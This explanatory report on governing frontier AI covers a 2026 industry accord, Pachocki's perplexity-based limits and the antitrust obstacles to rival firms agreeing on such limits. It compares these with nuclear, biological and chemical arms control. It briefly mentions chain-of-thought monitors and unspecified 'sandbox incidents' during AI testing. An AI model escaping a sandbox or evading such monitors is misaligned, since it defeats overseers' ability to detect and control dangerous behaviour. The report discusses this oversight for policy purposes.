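The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it has an outside auditor and a named body to receive the findings. The Seoul signatories largely left it to each company to decide how outsiders would check its work. But the body named in the accord is part of the company, and if the auditor finds something alarming and the board does nothing, the accord provides no penalty and no outside enforcer.

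None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, either, so a company could pass its audits and comply in full while building something it didn't know how to control. The signatories are also all American, while the Seoul list included Zhipu, a Chinese developer.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the same day that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them. The accord's text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility."

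It is too early to know whether the companies will keep to the accord. The history of earlier promises suggests they will set up the committees, hire the auditors, and come under the most pressure when an audit could delay a major model.

### What insiders are asking for

Many people inside these companies do not think the companies can manage the danger alone. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that AI labs should not be the only ones making the key decisions. He expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

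In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worry that AI will soon automate AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

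The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement contains no limit, deadline or promise by the companies. Someone could sign it while believing that these tools should be built but not used. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

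In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more concrete proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models on a common measure called perplexity. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, reports that he wants them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. An example of such a milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

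### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token over a text that the model did not see in training, so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

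*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes this measurement on its own internal source code. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from the time of the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for the newest. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 2.7. That seems a small change, given that the older model could converse fluently and the newest has produced new results on open problems in mathematics.

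Unlike a cap on training compute, a cap on perplexity also accounts for better training methods. A company that learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power could build a better model without exceeding a compute cap.

However, the blogger thezvi (2026) identifies two serious weaknesses in the measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it, for instance, to reason through problems. OpenAI's figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

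Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 each. If the first company's system splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 800, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, and the second model looks worse although it is just as good. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would still need a common text to test on. OpenAI won't share its private code with Google, and any public text may already be in somebody's training data. thezvi adds that OpenAI's sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its curve is partly an artifact of the measurement.

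No one knows which score is dangerous either, and even a perfect measurement would not reveal it. Pachocki does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start. That may be reasonable for a first attempt, and publishing the figures did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors can now see more clearly where it stands.

The proposal leaves nearly everything to the companies, which would agree on the limits and tests and check each other's safety claims. Altman backed the idea and, as thezvi reports, tied it to the White House accord's promise to establish common standards.

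Altman and Brockman then took it up in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, the first of which would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

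As Constantin points out, the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, because a limit that moves is still a limit if somebody other than the company decides when to move it. But the post leaves that decision to "society" without naming an institution, although in 2023 the same two men named one, an international authority like the IAEA. Altman has not given up on governments, since he asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards among countries.

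Altman has also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc. That is hard to reconcile with the clause OpenAI added to its policy in 2025, or with the argument in the November post that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind.

### What companies do better than governments

The case for relying on companies is stronger than this record might suggest. Companies often have access to their models months before outsiders do, and they employ the people who understand those models best. A regulator who wants to know what an unreleased system can do has to ask its developer. If the danger arises during training or internal testing, as it did in the sandbox incidents, only the developer's staff can notice it in time.

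Companies can also act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI could stop a training run without a parliament's approval. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Commission's powers to enforce it on general-purpose models began in August 2026. Detailed technical rules written in 2021 would probably have regulated the wrong things.

AI companies can also check each other to some extent. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. This is a small precedent for what Pachocki wants, although letting a rival examine next year's model would be a much bigger step than letting it test a product already on sale. Companies' safety policies have also been useful to governments. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish such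 a policy and follow it, and the law would have been difficult to write if no company had tried this first.

All this is a good argument for having companies run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether the results are acceptable. Aircraft makers also do most of their own testing, but a regulator decides whether the plane may carry passengers. This arrangement can fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. American officials did so with the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, though few people concluded that Boeing should certify its own planes.

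A company that can adopt a safeguard in a week can also drop it that quickly, and its rivals know this. Amodei, whose company has loosened its own promise, now wants Congress to legislate.

### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

If the companies agreed among themselves to hold back their most powerful models, they might be breaking American law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they did any good. A promise by the leading developers not to build models above a certain standard could look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

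Safety is a hard way to defend an agreement among competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had decided in favor of competition and a group of competitors could not overrule Congress by arguing that competition was dangerous. Unfortunately, AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making more or less the same argument.

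A closer parallel is the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Their agreement had the opposite purpose from a safety limit, but it also involved rivals deciding together how far to develop a technology. The authorities have reason to be suspicious, since a shared limit on AI would also protect the leading firms from competitors about to overtake them. European rules do allow exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers.

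Much of what the companies are doing now is fairly safe under antitrust law. They can share safety research, develop common tests and publish their own perplexity scores. Private talks about when each will release its next model would be much riskier. The president's presence at the signing would not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval by federal officials did not excuse price fixing by oil companies.

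Every way around the antitrust problem requires a government to act. Congress could pass an exemption. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and give those who follow it a defense against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. But an American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so companies that wanted to agree on a worldwide limit would need permission from several governments, or at least confidence that none of them would sue.

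## How were nuclear weapons brought under partial control?

Before any government had a nuclear weapons program, a few physicists tried to contain the technology by agreeing to keep it secret. Like companies trying to manage the danger from AI themselves, they were private actors who saw the danger early and tried to restrain one another without government help. The agreement collapsed because one laboratory refused.

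### The physicists' secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron struck an atom and made it give off two neutrons, those two could strike two more atoms, and the energy released would multiply very quickly. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy repugnant and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he had in mind.

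In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. A bomb now seemed possible if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, and he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that it might be better not to publish findings on this question. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question in New York, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea. But when their experiments in March suggested that each split atom released about two neutrons, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication.

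Szilard and his friends then telegraphed a well-designed proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

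Joliot's team refused because they believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual promise, and they needed to publish first to attract money for their own work. A mistaken press report that Americans had already announced the key result seemed to confirm their doubts. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, and scientists in Germany and Britain promptly alerted their governments.

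The French position may have been closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Weart thinks they would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them, instead of two refugees they took to be on the fringe of the Columbia group.

A second attempt to keep uranium research secret was more successful. In 1940, as German armies overran France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists, who held back the sensitive ones. Szilard had already helped to suppress Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, making it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and abandoned it for heavy water, which they never had enough of.

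Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes more cautiously that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, since the Germans were far behind for other reasons. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American articles on fission had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project later supplied the details.

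### A plan to own the dangerous plants

In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, proposed a much more ambitious form of control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas in the group's report. The group argued that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors would have to judge how the owner meant to use the plant, and the owner might change his mind after they left.

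The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do harmless things, such as medical research, under license. If inspectors found a country running its own plant that could make bomb material, that alone would be a violation, whatever the plant's purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its own territory.

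Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bombs first and setting up controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

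Hatz lists the explanations that historians and policy researchers have given for the failure, including Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Soviet leaders also saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This suspicion was reasonable, because they would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own bomb work while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews conclude that an AI agreement that locks in the leader's advantage would look just as unfair to the leader's rivals.

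A fairer version might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The atomic scientists had predicted an arms race and a war, but only the arms race followed.

### What companies did

Private companies built much of the first bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar above its costs. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee. But the government owned the plants and everything they produced, and the president decided what to do with the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited private ownership of bomb material. In 1954, Congress let companies operate nuclear reactors, but only with a license.

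So nobody had to rely on DuPont's good intentions. But this control was national, and it did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. It also worked only as well as each country's own rules, as Abdul Qadeer Khan's career showed.

Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, and a centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas very fast. Khan took the centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan, which then bought many of the parts from European firms. Export rules often covered complete centrifuges but not their components.

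From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold the technology on to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted about 10,000 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made some parts, engineers in Switzerland and Turkey supplied others, and a businessman in Dubai organized the shipments. The Malaysian company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying its parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television a few months later. How much Pakistan's generals knew is still in dispute.

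A careful supplier could refuse to sell to Khan, and some probably did, but he needed only one seller for each component. National export laws had the same weakness, because he could move production to a country with looser rules. In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to close this gap by requiring every member state to outlaw such trade.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the next year. According to one of the analyses that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

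The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology.

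About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The bargain is plainly unequal, and the countries without weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers don't keep their side. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). (SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, publishes yearly estimates of the world's arsenals.)

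### How safeguards work

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA's inspectors mostly keep track of material. They take what a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now. For example, a plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg. If the inspectors measure 88 kg, 2 kg is missing.

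Whether 2 kg matters depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA works with a "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium | 75 kg |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government has said that 4 kg can be enough, so critics consider the IAEA's figure for a significant quantity of plutonium too high. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is fresh and could go directly into a weapon.

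Bookkeeping works less well in very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals, and at some plants they are present all the time.

Inspectors can't find a secret plant by checking only the sites a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret program, partly in buildings next to ones they had regularly visited. Iraq had declared its nuclear material at the sites they checked and hidden the rest. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and take dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

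Inspectors also succeeded in Iraq. They dismantled its nuclear program in the 1990s, and in early 2003 they reported no sign that it had restarted. The United States invaded anyway and found that the inspectors had been right.

### Catching a violator and stopping one

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors analyzed samples from its Yongbyon complex and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The safeguards worked as intended, but detection did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years, then collapsed amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. In November 2026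 the IAEA said that North Korea was expanding a uranium enrichment plant (Euronews, *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026).

Iran's case is harder to judge because its strictest agreement ended before it could be fully tested. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kg. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step and in 2021 reached 60% enrichment, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

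In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors back into those sites since. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, as of June 13, 2025, and can't establish where it is now, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, and about 42 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment contains that much. Iran may therefore have enough for about ten bombs if it enriches the uranium further.

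Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency says it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Nuclear sites came under attack again in a war that began in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026).

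Bombing is the obvious alternative to a treaty, and it set back Iran's nuclear factories. But a government has to know where to bomb, and the attacks ended the inspections that helped to locate targets.

### What enemies agreed to

The United States and the Soviet Union made their first major nuclear agreement in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis almost led to war. They had argued for years about a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviets offered only two or three. The final talks took less than two weeks and produced a ban on all tests except underground ones. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's borders.

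A complete ban on nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it is not legally binding because it has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most governments have followed the ban anyway, and North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025.

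Later agreements went beyond testing to the weapons themselves:

| Agreement | What it limited | Main method of checking | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Satellites, air samples and other remote detection | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | Satellites, which both sides promised not to obstruct | United States withdrew in 2002 |
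| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, including permanent monitors at a missile plant in each country | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges and shared signals from missile tests | Expired in 2009 |
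| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year and regular data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |

The treaty on missile defense limited defenses, even though they save lives, because a side that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control was meant to remove weapons that made both sides less secure. It did not require the two governments to trust each other or settle their other disputes.

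For the first 15 years the two sides relied on satellites rather than inspectors, whom Soviet leaders regarded as spies. Mikhail Gorbachev reversed this policy in the 1980s, and inspections quickly became very detailed. Fujimoto and Benz describe one problem under the INF treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside but had different arrangements of warheads. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron emissions, so inspectors did not have to open them.

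New START used a similar compromise. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts uncovered its tip but left the individual warheads under soft covers. The inspectors could count the warheads without learning how they worked.

These treaties also left a lot out. New START did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, and it never included China. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits.

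### The position in late 2026

No treaty now limits the American and Russian long-range arsenals. Trump let New START expire and declined Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government says it wants a new kind of arms control that includes China. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, against roughly 4,400 in Russia's usable stockpile.

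On November 19, the leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen. The declaration they signed repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). It contains no limits, inspections or timetable.

### How much control there is

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The total number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen 83%, to about 12,187, by January 2026.

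South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons and sent them all to Russia by 1996. Others, including Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Libya, stopped before they had a bomb.

Some countries that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programs were later attacked. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia broke that promise in 2014. In Libya, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his program. Ukraine never had full control of its weapons, and Gaddafi's program was far from producing a bomb, so neither country could have just kept a working deterrent. But other governments have surely noticed what happened to them.

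The fall in warheads is also close to ending. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, to 9,745. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Researchers have also lost the official figures they used to rely on, because New START has ended.

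### Were the treaties responsible?

Kennedy's number described a possibility, so the gap between 25 countries and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Many countries had other reasons to do without the bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to abandon their programs. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and difficult to make, although Pakistan and North Korea made them while poor. Japan clearly could make them too, since it keeps more than 8,000 kg of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand significant quantities.

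Alliances don't explain why Sweden and Switzerland never built nuclear weapons, since both considered it and neither had a formal American guarantee. Nor do alliances explain Argentina and Brazil very well. The two countries moved away from their nuclear rivalry after military rule ended, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, and it made the decision they had already taken easier to trust. Statistical studies have tried to separate the treaty's effect from that of such decisions, with mixed results.

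Treaties and other pressures probably worked together. A country that would rather not build a bomb, as long as its neighbors don't either, needs to know what they are doing, and safeguards provide that information. American pressure on allies was also more effective once a common rule existed. But the treaty did little to stop determined governments such as North Korea's.

The evidence that treaties caused the fall in warheads is weaker. The American stockpile shrank by about a quarter between its peak in 1967 and 1986, as the military replaced old weapons, and no treaty required this. The biggest cuts came after the Cold War ended. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons, with no treaty and no inspections. This was still cooperation between governments, because each expected the other to respond, but it depended on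 unusually good relations. Russia never fully accounted for what it did with the weapons it had promised to withdraw. START, by contrast, gave each side evidence that the other was reducing its long-range forces.

Treaties deserve even less credit for the absence of nuclear war. No agreement limited nuclear weapons until 1963, by which time both superpowers had enough to destroy each other's cities. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Treaties may have strengthened deterrence slightly, for example by limiting missile defenses, but they did not create it. Deterrence also gave each country a reason to want a bomb, so it cannot explain why so few countries have one.

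Luck probably helped. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American warships reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo until another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American attack as a false alarm.

The role of luck is hard to judge, because nuclear war can be avoided for decades even when the risk is high. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since then, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been 0.99^77, or about 46%. At 3% a year, it would still have been almost 10%.

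## What do biological and chemical weapons show about scientists, firms and treaties?

Nuclear inspectors can track plutonium because it is rare and hard to make. Biological weapons are much harder to track, since a small sample of an organism can be grown into a large one and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Chemical weapons fall in between, because an army needs tonnes of them but many of the ingredients are also used in ordinary products such as dyes and pesticides. Governments have banned both biological and chemical weapons by treaty, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. Scientists and companies have also tried several times to control dangerous biology themselves.

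### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His government thought the weapons were unreliable, added little to a nuclear arsenal, and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins except for peaceful purposes. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

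One of those five, the Soviet Union, was cheating on a huge scale. Around 1973, after signing the treaty but before ratifying it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that did secret weapons work. The Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders really believed this, a right to inspect American laboratories might have helped.

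In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and no other country had the right to inspect the plant. The truth came out only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years because the three countries could not agree on access to Russia's military laboratories.

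### Why the inspection plan failed

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. American drug companies disliked it because a visitor might learn how they made a valuable product, or take away a trace of the microbe used to make it. Their trade association was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits.

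The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials said that the protocol would put business secrets and defensive research at risk and would still not catch cheats. The companies' lobbying mattered, but it was probably not decisive by itself, because the doubt about catching cheats was serious. A government can hide a weapons program inside legitimate research, and there may be no large stockpile to find.

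Governments put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, members had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last five working days begin on December 7. It decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another deep dispute, over export controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

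Progress is slow even on small points. In August, delegates had to settle whether an old promise to report "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. If members adopt the report, it would create a body for scientific advice, a body for international assistance, and another working group to discuss verification, so inspections would still be years away. If they don't, they are not bound by the parts they have already agreed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

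Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, since the treaty made them disreputable and gave governments that didn't want them a reason not to build them. But other governments would also have thought of Nixon's reasons for giving them up. The American government says that Russia and North Korea, both members of the convention, have offensive biological weapons programs. Russia denies it, and the convention still provides no good way to check.

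### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and 193 countries belong to it. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by how easily they could be used as weapons and how much legitimate industry needs them. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts report to their government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants to check these reports. Before the Covid pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year.

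A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The host can't refuse, but it may cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to the accusation. No government is publicly known to have demanded one. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return.

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors checked their destruction. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline.

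Chemical companies helped make this system workable. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections. They had little to lose, because they did not sell nerve gas and they secured rules to protect their trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that do not join. The main American chemical association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify. The drug companies had no such incentive in 2001, because the protocol would have subjected them to inspections and given them very little in return.

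### Cheating on the chemical treaty

In August 2013, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation shipped out of the country during a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on several towns.

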